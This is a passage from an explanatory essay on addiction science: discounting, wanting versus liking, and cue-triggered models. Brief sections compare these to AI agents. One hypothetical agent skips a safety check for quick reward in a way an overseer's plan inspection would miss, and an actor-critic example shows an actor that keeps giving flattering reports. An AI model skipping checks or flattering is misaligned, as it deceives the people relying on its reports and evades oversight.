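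Self-knowledge makes the second person worse off, because she has no reason to resist now if she is going to give in later anyway. A drinker who is sure he will relapse by Friday may see no reason to stay sober on Monday. But self-knowledge also gives an agent a reason to restrict its later choices, which a naive agent lacks. Strotz had described how a person who foresees the conflict can bind himself in advance or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow.

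The high-school smokers who wrongly expected to quit within five years look more like naive agents than sophisticated ones. But their mistake doesn't prove hyperbolic discounting, because they may have just underestimated how hard quitting would be.

### Could the curve be a sensible response to risk?

A delayed reward may never arrive, because the person who promised it may leave town or another animal may eat it first. If the chance of losing it is the same every day and the agent knows that chance, the agent should discount exponentially. In 1998 Peter Sozou showed that an agent uncertain about the rate of loss can have good reason to discount hyperbolically. Suppose the agent's probability for each rate falls exponentially as the rate rises, and the average rate is k. The chance that the reward survives for D days is then exactly 1 / (1 + kD), which is Mazur's hyperbolic discount curve.

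This happens because the choice between distant rewards matters much only if the danger is low. If the danger is high, the agent will almost certainly lose both the 50 in ten days and the 100 in thirteen. If it is low, waiting three more days adds little risk, so the agent should choose the 100.

But Sozou's argument doesn't justify breaking the resolution, even though it justifies the curve. Suppose the agent chooses the 100 and ten days pass without a loss. This is evidence that the danger is low, and it reduces the expected rate of loss from 1 per day to 1/11 per day. The 100, now three days away, is worth 100 / (1 + 3/11), or about 79. That is well above the 50 available now, so an agent that learns from the wait sticks to its choice.

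By Sozou's argument, an agent can reasonably make opposite choices between separate offers if each has its own unknown danger. Ainslie and Herrnstein's pigeons chose at long and short delays in different sessions, so their switch alone doesn't show that a bird changes its mind during a single wait. An earlier experiment, described in Ainslie's *Annotated Bibliography*, is better evidence of that. Pigeons could peck a key whose only effect was to stop them from pecking a later key for an immediate but inferior reward. Only a minority learned to peck the first key, but those birds did so reliably. An agent that expected to keep its preference would have had no reason to restrict its later choices.

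### Do people with addictions discount more steeply?

Researchers usually measure discounting by offering people choices between some money now and more money later, then finding the k that best fits their answers. *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011) combined 64 comparisons between people with an addictive behaviour and controls. The people with an addictive behaviour discounted more steeply, but by an average of only d = 0.15, where d is the gap between the group averages in standard deviations. A few very large surveys, one with more than 42,000 respondents, dominated this average, and they measured discounting with only one to three questions. Without the seven comparisons that used such short measures, d was 0.58. If discounting follows a bell curve in both groups, a gap of that size means a random person with an addictive behaviour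 discounts more steeply than a random control about 66 per cent of the time.

MacKillop and colleagues excluded the surveys after seeing that their results differed, which is a reason for some caution about the main estimate. But a method that gives large studies less weight produced an estimate of 0.49 with the surveys included, and adjusting for unpublished studies lowered the main estimate only to 0.43. The difference was larger in clinical groups (0.61) than among heavy users who did not necessarily have a disorder (0.45). Among the kinds of addiction with more than one clinical comparison, it ranged from 0.50 for alcohol to 0.87 for stimulants, although this variation could be due to chance. The only comparison for marijuana found a difference of 0.20, which was not statistically significant.

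How steeply people discount delayed rewards is a poor guide to how severe their addiction is. *Steep delay discounting and addictive behavior* (Amlung, Vedelago and colleagues, 2017) found an average correlation of 0.14 between discounting and measures of how severe an addiction was or how much people used. *The problems with delay discounting* (Bailey, Romeu and Finn, 2021) points out that such a correlation accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in severity, and that people with depression, schizophrenia or bulimia also discount steeply, so the measure can't distinguish addiction from other disorders. *Unsparing self-critique strengthens the field* (Stein, MacKillop and colleagues) replied that Bailey and colleagues had overstated the problems. Even if they did, 2 per cent is very little for something that some researchers have called a core process in addiction.

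Steep discounting seems to come before drug use, at least for tobacco. *Time-discounting and tobacco smoking*, a systematic review, describes a study of 947 young people in which the odds of starting to smoke rose by 11 per cent with each standard deviation of steeper discounting. Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, followed 1,668 people in four European countries between the ages of 14 and 22. People whose discount rate, k, was about 2.7 times as high as others' were 7 per cent more likely to move from never smoking to occasional smoking over a given period.

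The data from Dali and colleagues don't show that steep discounting matters for starting to smoke but not for escalating. Their estimate for the step from occasional to daily smoking, 9 per cent, was slightly larger than their estimate for starting, and missed statistical significance only because it was less precise. They nonetheless conclude that steep discounting did not predict that step. In a separate analysis, steeper discounting at the outset predicted a larger rise in how often people smoked.

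Smoking did not predict later changes in discounting. That counts against applying Orphanides and Zervos's 1998 model to tobacco, since in that model drug use makes people more short-sighted. The result may not extend to heavier smokers, because most daily smokers in the sample smoked fewer than ten cigarettes a day.

Recent work also suggests that how steeply people discount is not a reliable sign of addiction and can change. *Decomposing decision mechanisms in female substance use disorder* (2025) reports no significant difference in how women with a substance use disorder and controls discounted gains. A review by Chen, Wang and Fan (2026), *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use*, concludes that vividly imagining future events can reduce discounting and drug use.

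None of these group differences measures reversal, because a high k fitted to choices between money now and money later could describe either a person who reverses or one who prefers the earlier money however far away both sums are. Ainslie reports that when he and Varda Haendel looked for reversals directly in 1983, people with and without substance use disorders said they would temporarily prefer a smaller, earlier sum to a larger, later one. If most people reverse, reversal alone can't explain why only some become addicted, but it may still explain how an addicted person breaks a resolution.

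Choices about money may also understate how steeply people with addictions discount a delayed drug. According to *Observed and Normative Discount Functions in Addiction and other Diseases*, users of cigarettes, heroin, cocaine and alcohol discounted their drug more steeply than money. Someone who saves steadily for a pension could therefore still be unable to put off a drink.

### Short-sighted agents and agents that reverse

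Standard reinforcement learning discounts with a constant factor, gamma, which does not by itself produce this kind of reversal. An agent with a low gamma can still break a rule for quick reward. Suppose that skipping a safety check brings an immediate reward of 50, while doing the check brings 100 three steps later. With gamma at 0.7, the 100 is worth about 34 at the moment of choice, so the agent skips the check. Ten steps earlier, it would already have planned to do so.

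A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 per step would plan to do the check and then skip it. An overseer who inspected both agents' plans would catch the short-sighted agent in advance but find nothing wrong with the hyperbolic agent's plan. A higher gamma corrects the short-sighted agent. The hyperbolic agent would do the check if it had to make a binding choice early, while it still preferred to do it.

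Some agents discount future rewards neither at a constant rate nor hyperbolically. For example, an agent might plan over the next five steps and ignore everything later. When a reward of 50 is four steps away and a reward of 100 is seven steps away, it counts only the 50 and heads for it. Two steps later, both rewards are within five steps, and it prefers the 100. Like a hyperbolic agent, it abandons its plan, but it does so for the larger reward.

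A mixture of exponential learners can produce the human pattern of reversal. In 2009 Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish proposed a model in which many small learners, each with its own exponential rate, together discount roughly hyperbolically. A simple example is an agent with two learners, one with a gamma of 0.5 and the other with a gamma of 0.9, that acts on the average of their values.

- When the 50 is available now, it is worth 50 to both learners. The 100, three steps away, is worth 12.5 to the impatient learner and 72.9 to the patient one, an average of 42.7. The agent takes the 50.
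- When the 50 is ten steps away, the average values are 8.7 for the 50 and 12.7 for the 100. The agent prefers the 100.

Each learner always ranks the two rewards the same way. The impatient learner ranks the 50 higher, but when both rewards are far away, its estimates of them are close to zero, so the patient learner's estimates determine which reward has the higher average. As the 50 gets close, the impatient learner's estimate of it grows until the 50 has the higher average.

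Engineers can have practical reasons to train agents on several time horizons. In 2019 William Fedus and colleagues trained single networks to estimate value at many discount rates at once, and combined the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting. Learning several horizons together often improved performance on Atari games, whether or not the agent used hyperbolic discounting to choose its actions. An engineer can therefore get this benefit by training an agent on many horizons but letting it act on only one, which avoids the preference reversal.

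### Time preference in language models

A language model's choices about delayed money need not reflect the discount factor used in its training. Africa and Ting's models, for instance, received a reward for each answer, and their training involved no delays of weeks. When a model chooses between sums of money at different dates, its answer may mostly reflect what people have written about such choices.

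*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and various larger sums after delays of one to sixty months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. They compared how well a hyperbola and an exponential curve fitted these sums. The hyperbola closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it fitted the answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

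Suppose a model rates $1,200 in a year as equal to $1,000 now. If its discounting is hyperbolic, the equivalent amount in five years is $2,000, because each year adds $200. If its discounting is exponential, the amount is about $2,490, because each year adds 20 per cent to the previous year's figure. These are the formulas for simple and compound interest, respectively. A model could therefore fit a hyperbola without any pull toward immediate reward, either because it learned the human pattern from text or because it uses the easier arithmetic of simple interest.

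Estimates of language models' impatience vary. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 compared options by date first and considered the amounts only when the dates were the same. In *LLM economicus?* (2024), every model tested discounted more steeply than people do, over delays from one month to fifty years. *Utility Engineering* interprets larger models' hyperbolic discount curves as a sign that these models give considerable weight to the future. These works used different models and questions, so they don't establish a trend.

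The *Utility Engineering* experiment could not show a reversal, because one of its two options was always immediate. A test for reversal has to offer the same pair of rewards twice, once with the smaller one immediate and once with both far off. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) includes such a test, and classifies a model as a hyperbolic discounter only if it chooses the smaller reward in the first case and the larger one in the second.

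A switch between options does not by itself show hyperbolic discounting. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces an exchange in which a model preferred 17 cents in one week to 20 cents in four weeks, but switched to the 20 cents when the earlier sum fell to 16. When asked why, the model mentioned hyperbolic discounting. Yet only the smaller sum had changed, not the dates, so an exponential discounter, whose preferences stay consistent over time, could have switched at the same point. The model's misuse of the term is a reason not to rely on models' own accounts of their time preferences.

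Researchers can also look for the preference inside the model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses forced choices partly because each answer is a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. Researchers can alter the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes. The paper also cautions that curves designed for people may not best describe an AI system's choices.

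Even if a model consistently reversed its choices in such questions, the delays would be imagined ones that it read about in a single prompt. A closer parallel to the broken resolution would be an agent that chose the larger reward at the start of a long task and could choose again once the smaller one was within reach.

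## Can an agent want something it does not like or value?

A hyperbolic discounter who gives in to temptation values the smaller reward more at that moment. But Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, think that people with addictions can feel driven to take a drug that they barely enjoy, don't expect to enjoy and don't consider worth taking. They propose that the brain produces the pull toward a reward ("wanting") and the pleasure of receiving it ("liking") through different circuits, so one can grow without the other.

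### Pleasure without pursuit

In the 1980s, the dominant theory was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. When researchers blocked dopamine in animals, the animals worked less for rewards. But an animal may stop pressing a lever for food because it no longer enjoys the food or because the food no longer attracts it, and we can't tell which from its rate of pressing.

Facial reactions offer a separate measure. Newborn babies lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws at sugar, and gape and shake their heads at bitter quinine. In the taste reactivity test, researchers run a solution through a tube into a rat's mouth, film its face from below and count these reactions in slow motion. The rat doesn't have to do anything to get the taste, so the test works even on a rat that refuses to eat.

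Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, injected 28 rats with a toxin that kills dopamine neurons. Some lost 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum, a brain region that helps control movement and motivation. Such rats can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve even when food is within reach, so the experimenters fed them by tube. The analysis included only the 12 rats that refused all food throughout the tests. Those rats reacted to sugar and bitter quinine just as healthy rats did.

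Another neuroscientist, Jane Stewart, had suggested that such a result could mislead, because the brainstem can produce these facial reactions by itself. Perhaps the loss of dopamine had stopped the forebrain from controlling the face, and the forebrain no longer found anything pleasant. If so, the rats should have been unable to learn a new dislike, because that kind of learning needs the forebrain to control the face. Berridge and Robinson gave the rats a pleasant new taste followed by lithium chloride, which made them ill. The rats without dopamine learned to gape at the taste, as healthy rats did. Diazepam, a tranquilliser that makes food more palatable to rats, also increased their "liking" reactions as usual.

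Raising dopamine increases pursuit without increasing "liking" reactions. Electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, which activates dopamine neurons among others, makes rats eat avidly. Berridge and a colleague, Elliot Valenstein, found that it did not increase the rats' "liking" reactions to food and, if anything, increased signs of disgust. This suggests that the rats did not eat more because the food tasted better, and is a reason to doubt that Olds's rats pressed their pedals for pleasure. Morphine, by contrast, increases both eating and "liking" reactions.

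Studies of people support the same conclusion. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which drugs that suppress dopamine reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, rated chocolate and vanilla milkshakes normally even when they were apathetic about seeking rewards.

### What facial reactions cannot show

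Researchers can't tell from a rat's tongue movements whether it feels anything. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, therefore puts "liking" in quotation marks when he means a reaction that researchers can detect, whether or not conscious pleasure accompanies it. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and that science can't determine whether animals have such feelings. Berridge replies that we can't be certain of other people's feelings either, and that people's reports about their own emotions are often wrong. That is a good reason not to treat speech as the only evidence of emotion, but it doesn't establish what the rats felt.

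The test also works only for tastes and can't measure the pleasure of an injected drug, so the claim that dopamine doesn't produce drug pleasure depends more on what people report. Cocaine and amphetamine raise dopamine and make people euphoric, which Berridge and Robinson discuss as a possible problem for their view. Those drugs also affect other brain chemicals, so the euphoria need not come from dopamine.

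### How "wanting" grows

Berridge and Robinson published their theory of addiction, incentive sensitization, in 1993. As Robinson and Berridge now describe it, addiction develops as follows:

- A vulnerable person takes a drug repeatedly, with breaks between episodes. Genes, sex, hormones and past stress all affect who is vulnerable.
- The same dose gradually comes to release more dopamine than it did at first. This sensitization can last for years after the person stops.
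- The brain associates the drug's effects with things that accompany it, such as a pipe or a particular street. These cues begin to set off bursts of "wanting" directed at the drug.
- "Liking" does not grow in the same way. It may stay constant or decline while "wanting" increases.
- Stress, excitement or withdrawal can make a burst stronger, so that it surprises even someone with long experience of resisting.

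Critics of Robinson and Berridge's theory have objected that many addicts enjoy their drug as much as ever. Robinson and Berridge answer that the theory needs only a growing gap between wanting and liking. They accept some blame for the confusion, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed pleasure declining. They cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which those who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

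Occasional urges can be enough to cause relapse. Suppose a person who has stopped drinking has a 98 per cent chance of resisting each strong urge. The chance of resisting a hundred in a row is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. A person can therefore have control on almost every occasion and still be very likely to relapse.

### Working for a drug that seems to do nothing

In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for an infusion of cocaine or another for salt water. On some days the cocaine dose was so low that it caused no feelings of pleasure or arousal and no detectable change in the heart or circulation. The users said both buttons delivered a placebo, and often insisted they were trying them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they called a placebo, though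 they did not work for an actual placebo.

Robinson and Berridge interpret this as "wanting" without conscious desire or conscious pleasure. But a process that strengthened whichever press came before the drug would produce the same choices, without any pull toward the drug. The experiment shows that a drug can control behaviour without the user noticing its effects, but not which of these processes was responsible.

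Patients with Parkinson's disease provide evidence that dopamine can create strong conscious urges. Before treatment, they are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or develop behavioural addictions. Many then take drugs that help them move by directly stimulating dopamine receptors. According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45 per cent of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which sometimes lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, binge eating or pursuit of sex. Some patients also crave L-dopa, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, and visit several neurologists to get more of it, though they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do.

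These patients took the drugs for their movement problems, so an existing taste for gambling is unlikely to explain both why they took the drugs and why they gambled. Still, most of them did not develop such urges, so the drugs' effect depends on the patient.

### A repulsive cue that became attractive

If a cue attracts an animal only because the animal has learned that something good follows it, a cue for something unpleasant should not become attractive until the animal has new experience of what follows. Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested this with salt in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (Mike Robinson is not the Robinson who co-authored the theory.) A metal lever slid out of a wall, then a pump squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. The rats learned to turn away from the lever, and sometimes pressed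 themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever was followed by sugar, and a third by nothing.

After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic the signals of severe salt deficiency, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the lever without salt. The rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it the first time it appeared, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They did not become more attracted to the other levers. Once their sodium levels had recovered, the rats were much less attracted to the salt lever, although they had not tasted the strong solution since the day of the test.

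This is strong evidence that a cue's pull can change without new learning about the reward, but weaker evidence that an animal can want what it doesn't like. The rats' wanting conflicted with their past experience, but not with what they liked at the time. More than 80 per cent of them showed "liking" reactions to the lever itself, and they also "liked" the salt when they later tasted it.

### Rats that return to a shock

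Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge (2020) came closer to separating the two in *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain*. They made neurons in rats' central amygdala, a region involved in both fear and reward, respond to laser light. They put each rat in a box with a metal rod that gave painful shocks, and switched the laser on whenever the rat came within two centimetres of the rod.

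Control rats, whose neurons did not respond to the laser, touched the rod once or twice and then kept away. Many kicked bedding over it, as rats do with threats. The stimulated rats touched it about five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock but soon came back, and most chewed the rod. When the experimenters put a barrier in the way, the rats climbed over it about five times in a session. They also worked to hear a sound that had accompanied their encounters with the rod.

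To test whether the rats were seeking the laser itself, Warlow and colleagues let them turn it on by touching a metal spout, and only 7 of 29 did so often. The laser also did not make the rats seek out a similar rod without electricity. The stimulation may have dulled pain in a few animals, but the rats' flinching suggests that this was not the main explanation. In another part of the study, the same stimulation increased fear of a tone that came before an unavoidable shock. The stimulation therefore intensified motivation, and the situation determined whether this produced attraction or fear.

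When the experimenters turned the laser off, every rat still touched the rod at least once. After the first shock, the rats almost entirely stopped chewing it, and some began to bury it. Some of the attraction outlasted the stimulation, but most of it depended on the laser. A later experiment, *Wanting what hurts*, narrowed down the cause by stimulating only amygdala neurons that carry a type of dopamine receptor called D1. This was enough to attract rats to the rod, but stimulating neurons with D2 receptors was not.

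### A multiplier on learned value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, turned the idea into a formula. They start from the usual learned value, r + gamma × V(next), and multiply the immediate reward, r, by a factor, kappa, that depends on the state of the body and brain:

"wanting" now = kappa × r + gamma × V(next)

When kappa is 1, "wanting" equals the ordinary learned value, V. Hunger, amphetamine or sensitization can raise kappa above 1, and being full can lower it below 1. These changes affect "wanting" immediately but leave V unchanged. Each kind of reward has its own kappa, so a lack of salt makes a rat want salt and not sugar.

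Suppose that gamma is 0.9 and two cues come in sequence, the second just before sugar worth 10. The learned values are 9 for the earlier cue and 10 for the later one. If amphetamine raises kappa to 2, "wanting" for the later cue rises to 20, because the sugar comes immediately after it, while "wanting" for the earlier cue stays at 9. Zhang and colleagues recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that passes on signals from the reward circuits, while rats were given two such cues and then tasted sugar. Amphetamine and earlier sensitization both increased the neurons' response to the later cue most. Responses to the earlier cue, which carried the most new information, and to the sugar itself did not grow in the same way.

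Zhang and colleagues point out that their formula has the same form as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Doubling the value of an immediate reward has the same effect on choices as halving the value of all later ones, so a kappa of 2 corresponds to a β of 0.5. A person whose kappa is high only for a drug would be impatient for that drug but not for money. That would help explain why drug users discount their drug more steeply than money.

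Multiplication can't explain the salt experiment, because a negative value multiplied by a positive number stays negative. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues add the logarithm of kappa to the reward instead. If salt is worth −1 and kappa rises from 1 to 10, the new value is −1 + 2.3 = 1.3. Adding also preserves the order of the rewards. If three salt solutions are worth −1, −2 and −3, adding 4 to each gives 3, 2 and 1, so the mildest is still the best. Reversing the signs would make the nastiest solution the most attractive.

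One weakness of the model is that it needs one formula when a reward changes strength and another when it changes from bad to good. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* also compares the additive formula with dopamine recordings. In rats that had learned about a salt cue while their sodium was normal, the cue produced almost no dopamine response, whether or not they lacked salt when tested. But the formula predicts a clear rise in dopamine when the rats lack salt.

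A cue can also keep its pull when its reward loses value. The experiment in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation* made sugar less valuable to rats that had learned to approach a lever that signalled it. The rats then went less often to the place where the sugar arrived but approached the lever at least as much as before. A lower kappa for sugar should have weakened the lever's pull too.

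The broader claim, that dopamine does more than teach predictions, has better support. Some rats respond to a food cue by approaching the cue, while others go to where the food will arrive. Both groups learn that the cue predicts food. If dopamine carried only prediction errors, its response should move from the food to the cue in both groups, as it did in Schultz's monkeys. According to *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, the response moves only in the rats that approach the cue. Blocking dopamine prevents rats from learning to approach the cue but not from learning to go to the food.

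The kappa model also helps show how someone can break a commitment he still values. Suppose a man values a promise to stay sober at 10 and, from experience, a drink at 4. When he walks past his old bar, kappa for alcohol rises to 3, which raises his "wanting" for the drink to 12, and he goes in. The drink has outweighed the promise in that 12 is more than 10, but he still values the drink at 4 and would say so at the bar. This is closer to a bypass, because his own valuation, 4 against 10, doesn't decide what he does.

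### Withdrawal as a rival explanation

For much of the twentieth century, most researchers thought that addicts took drugs mainly to escape withdrawal. In 1974 the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit made this idea part of a general theory of emotion, the opponent-process theory. In their theory, a drug sets off a pleasant reaction, and the brain responds with an unpleasant one that brings mood back toward normal. With repeated use, the pleasant reaction stays the same, but the unpleasant one grows stronger and lasts longer.

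Suppose the pleasant reaction is worth +10. At first, the opposing reaction is −2, so the drug feels like +8, and the user feels −2 for a while after it wears off. After a year, the opposing reaction is −8, so the drug feels like +2, and the user feels −8 when it wears off. Another dose then brings a little pleasure and a lot of relief. On this theory, the addict wants the drug because he feels terrible without it, and he would recognise this as his reason.

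George Koob and colleagues later proposed brain mechanisms for the theory. In their account, long-term drug use weakens the dopamine system and strengthens stress signals in the amygdala, especially a chemical called corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF). The resulting distress, which can go beyond the physical symptoms of withdrawal, motivates further use.

Robinson and Berridge accept that many people take drugs to relieve distress, but they deny that this is the core of addiction. They point out that people relapse long after detoxification, and that a study of cocaine users found no lasting disturbance of mood during 28 days without the drug. They also dispute that CRF drives drug seeking only through distress. Stimulating CRF signals in the amygdala or striatum can make rats pursue food or drugs more strongly, yet the rats don't avoid the stimulation, though they should if it were distressing.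 Withdrawal may also increase "wanting" for a drug, so relapse during withdrawal doesn't show that the person was seeking only relief.

Supporters of the withdrawal theory reply that sensitization may matter only early in addiction. Some researchers found no sensitized dopamine response in rats that could take cocaine for six or more hours a day. According to Robinson and Berridge, those researchers tested the rats too soon. Heavy use also produces tolerance, which can hide sensitization for days or weeks, and experiments that waited 30 days did find sensitization. It was even stronger in rats that took cocaine in binges with breaks between them, as many people do.

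Brain scans have not settled the argument. Some show fewer dopamine D2 receptors in people with addictions, which supporters of the withdrawal theory interpret as a weakened reward system. Robinson and Berridge suggest that the loss may result from heavy drug use rather than cause addiction. They add that people don't expect drugs in a laboratory, which can suppress a sensitized response. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving until a long flight is nearly over.

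If researchers find no sensitization, defenders of incentive sensitization theory can reply that the test came too early, that the setting was wrong or that the people weren't addicted in the relevant sense. There is separate evidence for each reply, but together they make the theory hard to test. A fair test would fix the waiting period and the setting in advance. Withdrawal and incentive sensitization can operate in the same person, but on present evidence withdrawal explains much daily drug use, especially of opioids and alcohol, while sensitization better explains relapse after months without distress.

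### Does the theory cover opioids?

Much of the original evidence for incentive sensitization came from studies of cocaine and amphetamine, which act strongly on dopamine. In *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply to critics who think heroin is different. Aldo Badiani and colleagues argue that animals need dopamine to keep taking stimulants but not opioids. They also found that people and rats prefer to take heroin at home and cocaine elsewhere. David Nutt and colleagues point to brain scans of dependent users in whom heroin produced a high without measurable dopamine release.

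A high without dopamine release is consistent with the theory, which holds that dopamine doesn't produce pleasure. But the theory also predicts that drug cues will release dopamine, and the prospect of receiving heroin did not do so in these users. Robinson and Berridge reply that the users were on methadone, an opioid substitute, and had taken their last dose only 24 hours earlier, so tolerance could have hidden a sensitized response.

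They also argue that the scans are insensitive. The scans use a radioactive tracer that attaches to dopamine receptors, and dopamine pushes some of it off. In people who had used opioids but were not dependent, morphine reduced the tracer's binding by 8 to 9 per cent, which critics called very small. But in an earlier study of amphetamine, dopamine rose by 44 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in binding. At that rate, morphine would have raised dopamine to 4.5 to 5 times its starting level, though the rate may differ for morphine.

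The scans that found dopamine release suggest that opioids can raise dopamine in people, but none of the people scanned were addicted to opioids, so the scans can't show that the response grows as addiction develops. Other studies found that opioid cues, such as pictures or other reminders of the drugs, activated reward regions in users' brains and often produced craving, but those scans tracked blood flow and oxygen, not dopamine. It is therefore plausible that the theory applies to opioids, but the evidence in humans is more limited than it is for stimulants.

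### Agents that select and evaluate separately

If "wanting" can occur without "liking" in a brain, one part of an artificial agent might also select actions whose results another part rates poorly. Whether this can happen depends on the agent's design.

A simple Q-learning program can't want something it doesn't value. It keeps one estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation, and apart from occasional random moves it takes the action with the highest estimate. That estimate may be wrong, but the program has no second estimate that could conflict with it. The planning agents that Steven Byrnes describes also choose by a single value estimate. A conflict could arise if their designers added a fast, habitual policy that sometimes acted before the planner had finished.

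An actor-critic program has an actor, which selects actions, and a critic, which forecasts reward and uses its prediction errors to train the actor. Suppose that an honest report earns a reward of 8 and a flattering one earns 5, and that the actor flatters nine times in ten. The critic learns to forecast the average reward, 5.3. Each flattering report then produces an error of −0.3 and each honest one an error of +2.7, so further training moves the actor toward honesty. If engineers stop the training, the actor will keep flattering even though flattery earns less than the critic forecasts.

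That disagreement differs from "wanting" as Berridge and Robinson describe it, because the actor learned its preference slowly, whereas kappa changes a choice immediately without changing the learned values. An artificial agent would have something similar to kappa if a change in its internal state multiplied the value of one kind of reward when it chose an action, but not when it learned from the result. Standard actor-critic programs have no such multiplier.

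With language models, the answer can change between training and use. Some training methods include a critic, while others, like the one Africa and Ting used, only compare each reward with a running average. Engineers usually release the trained policy without the critic. The released model may call an action wrong and then take it, but this isn't evidence of two systems, because a single network produced both the judgement and the action. If engineers add a separate grader to check the model's proposed actions, there are two systems. The grader can prevent an action it scores badly only if it runs before the model acts.

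## How can a cue bring out behaviour the agent otherwise avoids?

A man who still values his promise to stay sober may pass his old bar and go in. In *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*, Bernheim and Rangel (2004) built an economic theory around such moments. They assume that addicts often use drugs by mistake, that past use makes people more sensitive to the cues that trigger these mistakes, and that addicts know this about themselves and plan around it.

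### Choosing well until a cue intervenes

In this model, a person can be in a cold mode or a hot mode. In the cold mode, he weighs the present against the future consistently, as Becker and Murphy's smoker does. In the hot mode, which a cue can trigger, he takes the drug regardless of what he would prefer. The hot mode bypasses his commitment completely, because his values play no part in the choice.

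He starts each period in the cold mode and decides how to spend it. He can do something enjoyable that exposes him to cues, such as going out with friends who drink, or something duller that exposes him to fewer. He can also enter rehab, where he can't use the drug, or deliberately take it. His level of past use rises by one step in each period he uses the drug and falls by one in each period he doesn't, though never back to zero. Cues have no effect on someone who has never used the drug, but they are more likely to trigger the hot mode as past use builds up.

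If we leave out a term that is the same for every choice, Bernheim and Rangel's equation gives the value of an activity as

u + p × (b − L)

Here u is how much he enjoys the activity, p is the chance that he ends up using the drug, and b is the drug's immediate benefit. L is the discounted future loss from moving up one level of past use instead of down one. In rehab p is 0, but he has to pay for the treatment.

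When b is larger than L, he takes the drug on purpose and cues make no difference, so he is a rational addict in Becker and Murphy's sense. When L is larger, each use is a mistake, and he has a reason to keep p low. Suppose b is 3 and L is 13, so each use leaves him 10 worse off. An evening out is worth 10, an evening at home 8, and rehab 5 after fees.

| Past use | Chance of use if he goes out | Chance of use at home | Value of going out | Value of staying home | Value of rehab |
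|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10% | 2% | 9 | 7.8 | 5 |
| Moderate | 40% | 10% | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Heavy | 80% | 50% | 2 | 3 | 5 |

All three users enjoy the same things equally, but the light user goes out, the moderate user stays at home and the heavy user enters rehab. The moderate user gives up 2 points of enjoyment to cut his risk of using the drug against his own judgement from 40 to 10 per cent. The smoker in Becker and Murphy's model would never give up any enjoyment to avoid a cue, because he never smokes against his own judgement.

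Some heavy users stop trying to abstain, which Bernheim and Rangel call resignation. If a person expects cues to keep him at a high level whatever he does, using the drug once more hardly makes his future worse, so L shrinks. Once L falls below 3, he takes the drug on purpose even in the cold mode. A drinker reasons this way when he drinks on Monday because he expects to relapse by Friday anyway.

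### Why a tax may not help

A person in the hot mode uses the drug at any price, so a tax only leaves him poorer. It can still discourage deliberate use outside the hot mode. Bernheim and Rangel derive a condition under which the best tax is zero or negative. They also prove that if cues can make a person use the drug when he would otherwise choose not to, he would be better off without them. Their model therefore supports measures that make the hot mode less likely, such as limits on advertising or cheaper treatment. Gruber and Koszegi's argument for a higher cigarette tax doesn't apply here, because their smokers still respond to the price at the moment of choice.

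The assumption that price has no effect in the hot mode is probably too strong. Smokers cut down when prices rise, although they may decide to do so in the cold mode. *A Foundation for Cue-Triggered Behavior* proposes a more general model, in which cues can also suddenly reverse choices about risk and about other people.

Many people also stop using drugs without treatment, and *Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* notes that Bernheim and Rangel's model does not explicitly cover this. The paper adds a process that makes the drug less rewarding with age and strengthens the person's control over the impulse. This process depends on past experience and expected consequences.

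### When resisting is itself a cost

In *Harmful Addiction* (2007), Gul and Pesendorfer explain the same behaviour without a hot mode. Their theory builds on their 2001 model of temptation, which they illustrate with a lunch menu. A woman would rather eat a salad than a burger, and would rather the menu had no burger at all. If there is one, she may give in and order it, or she may resist and enjoy her lunch less because of the effort.

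In their formula, each meal has an ordinary value, u, and a temptation value, v. She chooses the meal with the highest u + v, and her satisfaction is that total minus the highest v on the menu. Suppose the salad has u = 10 and v = 1, and the burger has u = 6 and v = 4.

- With only the salad available, her satisfaction is 10.
- With both available, she compares 11 for the salad with 10 for the burger and chooses the salad. Her satisfaction is 11 − 4 = 7, so resisting has cost her 3.
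- If the burger's v rises to 6, she compares 11 with 12 and chooses the burger. Her satisfaction is 12 − 6 = 6, the same as if the burger had been the only choice.

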